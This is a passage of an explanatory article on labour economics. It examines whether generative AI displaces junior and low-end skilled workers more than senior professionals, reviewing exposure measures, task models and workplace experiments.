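# Does AI take over the low end of skilled knowledge work, and how does that differ from replacing top professionals?

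## What counts as the low end, a typical worker and a top professional

Generative AI is software trained on large collections of human work to produce text, computer code, images and other material on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. People now use it in much of skilled knowledge work, meaning paid work such as writing, programming, accounting, legal drafting and analysis that takes some years of education or practice to learn. Many people claim that AI replaces beginners and cheap services in these fields but not experienced practitioners. Economists disagree about whether this is happening, partly because "the low end" and "replace" each have several meanings.

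### Four senses of the low end

The low end of a skilled market is still skilled work. A trainee accountant is at the low end of accountancy and probably has a degree. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic (2026) compared two groups of American workers, using data from just before ChatGPT's release. One was the quarter of workers in the occupations that now make the heaviest use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other was the 30 per cent whose tasks hardly ever appear in Claude's traffic, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The heavy-use group earned 47 per cent more on average, and 17.4 per cent had graduate degrees, against 4.5 per cent in the other group. The argument about AI and the low end is mostly about ranks within occupations like those in the heavy-use group.

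In a skilled field, "low end" can mean workers early in their careers or work sold at a low price. It can also mean low-quality work, regardless of who did it or what it cost, or easy tasks, which senior people also do. These meanings overlap often enough that writers switch between them without noticing.

Seniority doesn't always match the price or difficulty of the work, as two invented examples show. A copywriter with twenty years' experience sells product descriptions to online shops for $15 each. The work is good, but it is easy and priced near the bottom of the market. A graduate who joined an elite economic consultancy straight from university eight months ago builds models of how a merger would change prices. The graduate is among the firm's most junior staff, yet the problems are hard and clients pay a great deal for the answers. "AI took the low end" could describe two very different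 events here. If shops switch from the copywriter to AI, then AI has taken cheap, easy work from a veteran. If the consultancy stops recruiting graduates, a junior job has gone from the expensive, difficult end of the market.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks millions of American workers through the records of the payroll company ADP. It labels workers aged 22 to 25 "early career" and those aged 50 and over "senior". Age is an imperfect proxy for rank, since someone who retrains as a programmer at 45 counts as mid-career in their first week. The records also don't measure the quality of anyone's work, and they would leave out the hypothetical copywriter, who is a freelancer.

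A *typical worker* here means someone near the middle of those who do the work for pay, not a member of the general public. Most adults have never written a product description for money, and a middling professional very likely writes better ones than they would, so a system that beats the average adult may still fall short of a typical worker. A *top professional* is among the best few per cent of a field, measured by the quality of the work or by what clients pay. These two measures can rank people differently, since clients also pay for reputation. Any claim that AI has reached "human level" therefore depends on its human baseline, meaning the people testers compared the system with and the conditions those people worked under.

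### What "replace" can mean

If an AI system drafts the contracts that trainees at a law firm used to draft, it has replaced the trainees at that task, but they may keep their jobs and spend the time checking drafts or talking to clients. A large Danish study, described in the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?*, found roughly this pattern. AI changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but it had no effect so far on their employment, hours or earnings.

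The firm might instead hire four trainees next year where it used to hire ten. Nobody would lose a job, and no particular graduate could identify the position they missed out on. Or the firm might keep hiring ten but pay them less, or dismiss some of its current trainees. People call all of these replacement, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

So far, AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has caused layoffs. In the payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI lost ground because firms hired fewer of them, while the rate at which these workers left or lost their jobs fell. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also reports few layoffs but reduced hiring, based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026)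 report that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. Because Anthropic is expanding, a smaller share may not mean fewer juniors, and neither Anthropic nor its customers are typical employers. SIEPR notes that some firms that cite AI when announcing layoffs seem to want cash for AI investment or to undo over-hiring from the pandemic.

The distinction affects which statistics can show a change. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous occupation to report, so surveys do not count that person as an unemployed programmer, and some such graduates go back to university or stop looking for work. Hiring can therefore fall without raising an occupation's measured unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, but they did find that the rate at which people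 aged 22 to 25 started jobs in those occupations had dropped by about 14 per cent compared with 2022, a result that only just reached statistical significance.

Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an argument by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson that a job is a bundle of tasks, some requiring more expertise than others. If technology removes the less expert tasks, fewer people may hold the job while those who remain earn more. If it removes the more expert ones, wages may fall. Base salaries in the payroll data moved little in either direction, but they exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the high-income occupations where AI use is heaviest. For freelancers, job loss and pay cuts are harder to tell apart, because they have no employer to dismiss them and replacement means fewer orders or a lower price for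 each.

### Substitutes, complements and demand

Economists call it *substitution* when AI does work that a person would have been paid to do. They call AI a *complement* when it makes a person's work more valuable, so that demand for that person holds or rises. The contract-drafting system substitutes for the trainee but may also complement the partner, who can now apply their judgement to more clients' work in the same hours.

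*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives a numerical example of an occupation that initially produces ten reports using software and analysts' hours. If software cannot easily replace the analysts, better software raises output to about 13.3 reports from the same hours. The analysts are a bottleneck, which limits the gain and keeps them necessary. If software can easily replace them, output rises further because it no longer depends much on their work.

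Whether a gain like that costs jobs depends on how many more reports people want. Take the product descriptions again, with easier numbers. Say each takes an hour and costs $40, and shops order 100 a week, which makes 100 hours of work. AI then halves the time, and competition halves the price. If shops now order 150 a week, the work shrinks to 75 hours. At 200 orders it is back to 100 hours. At 300 it is 150 hours, and the trade needs more copywriters than it did before AI. The arithmetic is only

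hours of work = quantity sold × hours per unit.

Economists measure how buyers respond to price by the *elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by one per cent. If the price falls in proportion to the labour needed for each unit, total hours rise when the elasticity is above 1 and fall when it is below 1.

In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied two centuries of American cloth, steel and car production. Output per worker rose fairly steadily in all three industries, but employment grew at first, for a century or more in cloth and steel, and only later shrank. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothing, so people bought much more cloth as it got cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts increased sales little. In Bessen's account, whether employment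 grows or shrinks depends on the elasticity of demand, meaning how much sales rise when prices fall, and the speed of automation determines how quickly employment changes.

Nobody yet knows where writing or software falls on that curve. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes the optimistic case that cheaper code makes many small programs worth building for the first time, but calls the size of the effect an empirical question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI raised productivity by 15 to 30 per cent in most experiments in real workplaces. If productivity rises by 25 per cent, sales must also rise by 25 per cent to keep total hours the same.

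Even rising demand may not protect jobs. Bessen's history covers employment in whole industries, and a growing industry may still not need beginners if seniors using AI absorb the extra work. If AI can write product descriptions without a copywriter, shops may order ten times as many and give none of the work to people. This is why *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* makes the hope of more jobs conditional on buyers responding strongly to price and technology being a poor substitute for labour.

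### Exposure scores

To look for AI's effects in employment data, researchers first need to know which jobs it might affect. An *AI exposure* score is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of that work people use AI for. The standard version comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which uses the US government's O\*NET database of the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. A task is labeled E1 if a chatbot alone could do this, E2 if it would take additional software built around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. The usual score, β, is the average across an occupation's tasks, with one point for each E1 task, half a point for each E2 task and zero for each E0 task.

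A job might have four equally weighted tasks: writing letters (E1), searching the firm's own records (E2), updating its accounts (E2) and meeting clients in person (E0). Its β would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues state that the measure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them, so this score does not mean that AI can do half the job, let alone that half the people in it will lose their jobs.

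By this measure too, AI affects skilled work most. No workers in occupations that need about three months' preparation had jobs with a β above one half, compared with 34.5 per cent of workers in the second-highest of five levels of preparation and 26.5 per cent in the highest.

The choice to give E2 tasks half a point affects how many workers count as exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the index with newer models and varied that weight. In their main version, they counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 original when E2 tasks got half a point, but more when E2 tasks got none. They argue that no data can settle how much credit to give for software that does not exist yet.

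β estimates what AI could do. What people use it for is a good deal less. Massenkoff and McCrory built a second score, *observed exposure*, which counts a task only if β rates it as feasible and enough work-related use of Claude shows up for it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works along with the model gets half. In computing and mathematical occupations β covers 94 per cent of tasks and observed exposure 33 per cent. Authorising drug refills, for example, gets the top β rating, but the two economists had not seen Claude do it. Law, missing software or the need for a human check can each hold a feasible task back. Observed exposure errs the other way, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, because lawyers who use a specialised legal service leave no trace in Claude's logs.

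Both scores are assigned to whole occupations and don't measure a worker's rank. A programmer in the first month of work has the same exposure score as one with twenty years of experience. To learn whether AI affects juniors more, researchers have to combine the score with another measure, usually age.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers usually use such scores for *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. Four numbers from Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate the method, with employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in November 2022 set to 100 in both groups.

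| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed two-fifths of occupations | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Other three-fifths | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The difference between the two changes is −21 points. If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, the index would be 110. It is 89, which is 19 per cent lower.

Attributing that shortfall to AI assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without it. That assumption is shaky because the exposed occupations had already boomed and then slipped back relative to the others around the pandemic. The economists themselves present the gap as a description, not a causal estimate. The gap can also understate or overstate AI's effect. If AI held back hiring equally in all occupations, the gap would be zero. If graduates who failed to get programming jobs took less exposed ones instead,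 the gap would overstate the jobs lost, because employment would fall in one group and rise in the other.

### Four competing views

One view is that AI takes over junior work, much of which rests on codified knowledge (the kind people can learn from texts), and makes seniors more valuable for their tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. Another is that AI helps weaker workers most, so they catch up and the best lose part of their advantage. A third is that junior hiring is weak, but mainly because of interest rates, pandemic over-hiring and remote work rather than AI. The fourth is that AI will take over the low end first and senior and top professional work later, because it is becoming a "general labor substitute", a phrase that Fortune (2026) links to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

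## The case that AI takes junior work and makes senior workers more valuable

The first of the four views holds that juniors rely mainly on codified knowledge, so firms give them work that follows written rules and that someone can check. AI learned from texts that contain such rules, and it does this work well. Seniors add tacit knowledge and can tell when a plausible draft is wrong, which should matter more as drafts become easier to produce. Each of these premises is plausible, but none holds for every job.

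### Codified and tacit knowledge

On their first day, a trainee at a law firm can look up codified knowledge, such as the notice period for ending a certain kind of contract. They will have to sit through many disputes before they have the tacit knowledge to predict whether a particular supplier will back down after a phone call.

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, model what happens when AI supplies codified knowledge to everyone. In their model the codified knowledge that goes into a job is a sum,

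Z = E + M,

where E is what the worker learned at school and M is what the machine supplies. Say one worker has 10 units of E and another has 5. Without AI, the better-educated worker has twice as much to work with. If AI gives each of them another 20 units, they have 30 and 25, a lead of only a fifth. And if the job also needs tacit knowledge, which codified knowledge cannot easily replace, then tacit knowledge becomes the scarce ingredient and employers should pay more for it.

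American pay data fit the part about schooling. The three economists compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT's release, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 per cent higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, that premium fell by roughly 0.55 percentage points relative to the premium in the least exposed occupations.

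Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in employment. They scored occupations for codified knowledge, mainly by how much formal education the work requires, and for tacit knowledge, mainly by how much experience and on-the-job training it requires. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and mid-career and senior employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores. The tacit result remained statistically significant after they controlled for the share of workers with degrees, but the codified result did not. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of codified knowledge from whatever else has hurt graduates since 2022. Like exposure scores, these scores also don't measure rank within an occupation.

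Some junior work is not codified, and managers seem to treat it differently. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the tasks were standardised, while the rest read that they called for professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. If managers act on such answers, a beginner who works on hard problems, like the merger analyst described earlier, is safer than their rank suggests. But the work was hypothetical, and managers may choose differently when they have a real budget.

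The premise that AI is best at codified work is also open to dispute. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, point out that earlier software already automated office work that people could reduce to rules. They argue that AI is new because it learns from examples and so can acquire tacit knowledge too. If they are right, the case that AI is best at checkable work is stronger than the case that it is best at codified work. A firm can easily specify a standardised task and compare the result with a known answer, so the task is easier to delegate to a machine, whatever kind of knowledge the machine uses.

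### A firm with 100 cases

A hypothetical firm shows what follows if the premises hold. It handles 100 cases a month, 80 routine and 20 hard. Juniors handle the routine cases and seniors the hard ones, at 10 cases per person, so the firm employs 8 juniors and 2 seniors. AI then takes three-quarters of the routine cases, or 60 a month. The table also shows what happens if demand grows while AI still takes three-quarters of the routine cases, and what happens if AI takes three-quarters of the hard cases instead.

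| | Routine cases left to people | Hard cases left to people | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| AI takes routine cases | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| … and demand doubles | 40 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| … and demand quadruples | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| AI takes hard cases | 80 | 5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| … and demand quadruples | 320 | 20 | 32 | 2 |

At first the seniors gain nothing. Two of them still handle 20 cases, and they make up half the staff only because six juniors have gone. They gain when lower costs bring in more work. If demand rises to 50 cases, the firm is back to ten employees, but five of them are seniors. It doesn't need eight juniors again until demand reaches 80 cases, when it also needs eight seniors.

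Sales would quadruple only if demand responded strongly to price. If AI costs nothing, seniors earn twice as much as juniors, and the firm passes the whole saving on to its clients, the wage bill falls from 12 junior salaries to 6 and the price halves. For sales to quadruple in response, the elasticity of demand has to be about 2, whereas an elasticity of 1 was enough to keep total hours steady in the earlier copywriting example.

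If AI takes the hard cases instead, the juniors keep their jobs, the firm needs only half of one senior's time, and growth in demand goes mostly to juniors. In this arithmetic, which group benefits depends entirely on which cases AI can do.

### The tasks that juniors keep

The 100-case firm leaves out AI's effect on how fast people do the work that remains. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) includes this effect in a model that orders a firm's tasks from the simplest to the most complex. Juniors do everything below a cut-off and seniors do everything above it, because the seniors' advantage grows with complexity. AI automates the simplest tasks, up to some point below the cut-off. It also makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, and juniors gain at least as much as seniors.

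Demand for juniors then changes in three ways. The *displacement effect* is the loss of the automated tasks. The *productivity effect* is the change in the junior hours that each surviving task needs. The *reallocation effect* works in the juniors' favour: with AI's help they can take over some tasks just above the old cut-off. The framework holds the firm's output and wages fixed, and for each task that juniors keep it gives

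junior hours after AI ÷ junior hours before = ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1).

Here δ is the proportional rise in a junior's productivity, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. ρ is at most 1 and reflects the firm's shift towards tasks that AI has made cheaper. If the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and ρ is 1. A tool that makes juniors 25 per cent more productive then cuts the junior hours it needs to 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of what they were. So a firm can need fewer juniors because its tool makes each of them much more productive. If σ is above 1, the firm may instead use enough extra junior output to keep junior hours from falling.

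Seniors don't gain in this framework either. AI automates none of their tasks, but juniors may take over some of them. When σ is 1 or less, the tasks seniors keep take no more hours than before, and usually fewer. Hosseini and Lichtinger thus explain why demand would shift towards seniors *relative* to juniors. Seniors gain outright only if the firm grows or an hour of their work becomes more valuable, and both lie outside the framework.

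The managers in Rost and Stephany's survey expected their hiring of experienced staff to fall over the next two years, though by less than their hiring of beginners. Before collecting any data, Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would expect AI to increase their hiring of experienced staff.

Hosseini and Lichtinger tested their mechanisms on 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 American firms. They compared firms that had advertised for people to bring generative AI into their work with firms that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They counted the two lowest of seven grades as junior and the rest as senior. At the adopting firms, the tasks most exposed to AI tended to disappear from junior advertisements but not senior ones. This supports displacement, although the result for juniors alone was only marginally significant. They found no sign of senior tasks moving into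 junior advertisements, the one mechanism that would help juniors, so it seems to have been weak up to early 2025.

They also used Anthropic's data on how people work with Claude. For occupations that employ mostly juniors, people handed the task over to the model in more than half of the conversations, rather than working through it with the model. For occupations that employ mostly seniors, the share was 40 per cent. The gap is in the direction the theory requires, but 40 per cent is still a lot of senior work to hand over. The theory allows for some automation of senior tasks, provided that a larger share of what AI automates is junior work.

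### Shifting effort to other tasks

Workers can lose tasks to AI without losing their jobs, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that it matters how the lost tasks are spread. Two jobs could each have ten tasks, with AI able to do half of every task in the first job, and all of five tasks but none of the other five in the second. The average exposure is the same, but the person in the second job can put the freed hours into the five tasks AI can't do, while the first job has no such tasks. The paper contrasts a customer-service chatbot, which affects most of an agent's work, with software that files expense reports and doesn't affect the rest of the job.

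They measured this with résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's average exposure to AI cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. An equally large rise in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5 per cent. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which made up for much of the remaining loss. To separate AI's effect from the tendency of thriving firms to adopt it, the economists used differences in where firms had long recruited. AI was cheaper to adopt for firms that had long hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates.

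This supports the case for seniors if their jobs are more varied than juniors' jobs. A partner who no longer reads first drafts can spend the time with clients, but a trainee who spent the whole week on first drafts has no other tasks to shift to. Hampole and colleagues compared occupations by pay rather than seniority. They found that AI replaced more of the tasks in higher-paid occupations, but that those occupations also gained more from shifting effort to other tasks. Most of their data predate generative AI, though, and a general-purpose chatbot probably affects more of a person's tasks than the specialised systems of the 2010s did.

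### How far one senior's knowledge can reach

In the 100-case firm, somebody had already sorted the routine cases from the hard ones, but in practice people often find out that a case is hard by trying it. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) shows why firms then arrange people in a hierarchy. Less knowledgeable workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the others up, so that experts spend their time only on exceptions. This theory offers the best reason to think that AI could make a senior's hour more valuable, because it explains what limits the number of problems a senior can help solve.

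Ide and Talamàs added AI to a version of this model, in which one expert can support a team of

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. Here z is the share of cases that a worker solves alone, and h is the time that the expert needs to answer a question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a case. If workers solve 80 per cent of cases and a question takes half as long as a case, the expert can support 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10 workers. If the workers solve 90 per cent, the expert can support 20.

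If the workers are instead AI agents that can each solve 80 per cent of cases, ten of them working alone would be expected to finish 8 cases out of 10. With an expert who can solve 95 per cent, the team finishes 9.5. In the model, an agent costs only what it could produce alone, so the expert keeps the other 1.5. An expert who can solve 99 per cent keeps 1.9. Working alone, these two experts would produce 0.95 and 0.99, a difference of 0.04, but leading a team increases the difference to 0.4. Experts could lead human teams before AI, but people of the same ability cost more than the agents because firms compete for them.

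AI that knows as much as the people in routine jobs therefore benefits the most knowledgeable people. It also moves some of the more knowledgeable routine workers into problem-solving. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey of lawyers working on mergers, in which juniors relieved of document review spent more time with clients. The least knowledgeable people can lose, because they compete with AI for routine work and the best experts supervise the AI instead of them.

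Nobody in the main model becomes unemployed, because Ide and Talamàs assume there is always more work than people and machines can do. In an extension where computing power is so plentiful that the work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. The 100-case firm is closer to that extension because its number of cases is fixed.

In the same model, the effect reverses once AI knows as much as the experts. AI then pushes the less knowledgeable experts back into routine work, while the least knowledgeable workers gain because they can get help cheaply. The very best experts still benefit, as long as answering questions does not take too much of their time and some cases remain that AI cannot solve. Mid-ranking seniors, whose knowledge is close to the AI's, lose. If AI can only give advice and not do the work, the least knowledgeable workers gain the most, and the rival view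 that AI erodes the advantage of the best starts from this result.

The model may overstate how much work one expert can support, because it assumes that workers know when they are stuck and ask for help. An AI system can produce a wrong answer with no sign that it needs help, so someone has to check even the answers that look fine. In the 100-case firm, suppose a senior checks each of AI's 60 cases in a tenth of the time it takes to handle one. The checks then take as long as handling 6 cases, or 0.6 of a senior's time. If each check takes a third of the time, the checks take as long as handling 20 cases, and the firm needs two more seniors. The wage bill is then 10 junior salaries, compared with 12 before AI and 6 with AI but no checking. If the firm can't find two more seniors, it can handle only 50 cases a month, because its current two have to do both the hard cases and the checks.

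Checking AI's output raises the demand for seniors but also limits how much work each of them can cover. Juniors' work needs checking too, so the comparison with juniors depends on whether AI's output takes more or less of a senior's time. It also depends on the task. The German managers rated human oversight of AI as more important for complex work than for standardised work, although by only 0.15 points out of five.

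### Senior know-how that loses value

Part of what veterans know concerns tools and procedures that AI may replace. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found a pattern in American pay that fits this. In the occupations most exposed to AI, the pay gain from one more year of experience rose by about 0.26 percentage points for people three years into their careers, relative to less exposed occupations. The gain showed no clear change at fifteen years and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five. The economists suggest that people learn fastest from practice early on and AI makes that learning more valuable, while later years add more know-how tied to the old way of working. The figures measure what an additional year adds to pay, so they do not mean that veterans now earn less than beginners. They also cover only employed people, so a change in whom firms hire could affect them. But they suggest that experience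 gains value mostly in the first years of a career, which does not quite fit the prediction that AI makes senior workers more valuable.

Juniors might also take over senior tasks with AI's help. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) simulates a firm in which juniors do a wider range of work while their own average skill falls from 0.73 to 0.39 on the model's scale, because the tool supplies the competence. Tacit knowledge protects the simulated seniors only as long as their tasks still require it, and the firm does not control how long that is. The job advertisements that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied showed no sign of juniors taking over senior tasks, but the data end in April 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since.

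These arguments about juniors and seniors all place work on a single scale from easy to hard, with AI somewhere along it. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead gives problems two dimensions, so a person may know more than AI about one and less about the other. In that case, neither the person nor AI ranks higher overall. A hierarchy can still be useful, because whoever tries a problem first screens it for the other, and because the two together may solve problems that neither could solve alone. In a law firm, for example, AI might be good at an obscure point of tax law that a partner used to handle, but bad at a trainee's old task of persuading a reluctant witness to return a call.

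## The case that AI helps weaker workers most and erodes the advantage of the best

The arguments that AI favors senior workers and that it favors novices both assume AI can supply part of what experts know. People who expect novices to benefit reason that if a novice with AI works almost as well as an expert, employers should want more novices and pay a smaller premium for expertise. The MIT economist David Autor made a hopeful version of this argument in 2024. According to Quartz, he thinks AI could let more workers make the high-stakes decisions now made by highly educated professionals such as doctors and lawyers.

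Most experiments on AI at work have found that it narrows the gap in output between weaker and stronger workers, which economists call *skill compression*. But the experiments measured how well people did a task, and firms also consider other things when deciding whom to hire.

### How AI passes on what the best workers do

The most detailed evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American seller of business software. From late 2020 the firm gave some of them an assistant, built on the early OpenAI language model GPT-3, that suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers, so it could learn skills that nobody had written down, such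 as when to ask another question before proposing a fix.

The firm could train only a few agents at a time, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The fifth of agents with the weakest records gained 36 per cent, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change. Inexperienced agents gained more even when the economists held skill constant. After two months, agents who had the assistant from their first day were solving 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

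With the assistant, the strongest agents resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that its recommendations distracted these agents, or that accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one. The strongest agents still followed more of the recommendations over time. This could make later versions of the assistant worse, since they would be trained on less original work from the best agents.

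The novices seem to have retained some of the expertise. During outages, agents who had used the system for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the improvement was clearest among those who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger decline among the strongest agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In early 2024 the company gave a similar assistant to about half of 5,940 support agents, chosen at random. For the weakest fifth, access raised customer ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. For the strongest fifth, access lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers came back with the same problem. These agents handled several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have led them to spend longer in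 other chats before returning to a waiting customer.

It is uncertain how much AI narrowed the gap between weak and strong agents at Alibaba. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment, but customers rated only about 15 per cent of chats. Some agents must have landed in the bottom fifth through bad luck, and their ratings would have recovered without AI. Yet the estimated gain from AI, 0.81 points, is about the same as the total rise in the bottom fifth's average rating, 0.80 points. Either similar agents without the assistant did not recover at all, or the estimate includes some of that recovery. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond checked for the same problem and found that output rose among weak, middling and strong agents alike, which luck alone would not explain.

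Neither study included top professionals, meaning the best few per cent of a field. The "top performers" in the Alibaba experiment were good recruits, since everyone in it had been in the job for less than a year.

### The same pattern in writing, consulting and translation

Two early experiments made skill compression well known. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 per cent, raised quality by 18 per cent and reduced the inequality between writers.

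The other experiment tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which accepts about 1 per cent of applicants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), whose results were first published in 2023, describes how 385 of them completed 18 tasks involved in developing and marketing a new shoe. Graders gave the consultants without AI an average of 4.4 out of 10. Those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, or 5.9 if they had also had a short introduction to using it. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task improved by 31 per cent, and those in the top half by 11 per cent.

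Luck matters here too, because those percentages appear to compare each half's scores with AI to its own earlier scores without it. Among consultants with the same access to AI, those who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, on average. Some of the bottom half would therefore have caught up even without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also note that "lower skill" is relative, since almost any other employer would consider these people highly skilled. All of them were early in their consulting careers.

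Both experiments used models that are now old, but better models have not yet reversed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) compared translators who worked with models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model cut the slower half's translation time by 21 per cent and the faster half's by 5 per cent.

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) studied a wider group than people a firm had already selected. In late 2025 they asked 1,174 Argentine adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some could use GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Without AI, people who had finished more than half of a degree or similar course outscored people with less education by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, the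 gap was 0.14, about a quarter as large. The task required no specialist knowledge, so the result applies more to general office work than to law or accountancy.

### When stronger workers gain more

Some experiments find that AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker workers. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of AI's effect on workers in the same job. The gap narrowed in seven, including the early writing and consulting experiments, and widened in three, on investment analysis, competitive debating and running a small business. Cruces and colleagues summarise the business experiment, in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received advice from an AI assistant. On average, the advice had no significant effect on revenue or profit, but it helped entrepreneurs who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. Results for programmers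 also conflict.

One explanation is that compression happens on simple tasks and stronger workers gain more on complex ones. Benzell and Myers argue that two other things matter: how good AI is compared with each worker, and whether the people who are good at one part of the job are also good at the rest. They treat a job as two tasks, and in the simplest version of their model a worker's output is

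output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2).

A worker hands a task to AI whenever AI does it better than they would. Suppose a job consists of writing and analysis. The stronger worker scores 9 in writing and 4 in analysis, and the weaker worker scores 4 and 1. AI can do only the writing.

| | Stronger worker's output | Weaker worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| AI writes at level 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
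| AI writes at level 36 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

At level 9, AI is better than the weaker worker and no better than the stronger one, so only the weaker worker gains. At level 36, both hand over the writing. They then differ only in analysis, and better writing makes good analysis more valuable. The same product can therefore narrow the gap in one year and widen it a few years later. In proportional terms, however, AI has still reduced inequality, because the stronger worker starts with three times the weaker worker's output and ends with twice as much.

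The gap can widen from the start if the two workers are good at different things. Suppose the stronger worker has a skill of 16 in analysis and 1 in writing, while the weaker one has 1 in analysis and 4 in writing. Their outputs are 4 and 2. An AI system that writes at level 4 raises the stronger worker's output to 8 and leaves the weaker one's at 2.

The model fits the early experiments reasonably well. People with strong verbal skills also tend to have strong mathematical skills, and the AI of 2023 wrote better than weak writers but worse than the best ones. But the model is still an explanation after the fact, because testing it would require experiments that measure each worker's skill at each task and compare that skill with AI's.

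It also assumes that workers know when AI is better than they are, and they often do not. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave another 373 consultants a business case for which GPT-4 tended to suggest a plausible but wrong answer. The right answer was reached by 84 per cent of those without AI, 71 per cent of those with GPT-4, and 60 per cent of those who also received the introduction to using it. When advice is unreliable, people who can judge it have an advantage, which may be why the struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs lost money.

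Skill at using AI can differ from expertise in the field. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at getting useful answers from the model and checking them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. AI might then reduce the advantage of today's experts and create a new one for people who are good at using AI.

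### Expert and inexpert tasks

Skill compression describes what happens when AI helps with a task. If AI takes over the task completely, the effect on pay and jobs depends on what work is left. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) base their theory on the assumptions that a worker can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over.

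An imaginary town has 40 tax preparers. They all spend part of the day copying figures from clients' papers, which most adults could learn to do in a week, and part of it deciding which deductions the law allows, which takes years to learn. Ten know the law thoroughly, and the other 30 can handle only an occasional easy question about it.

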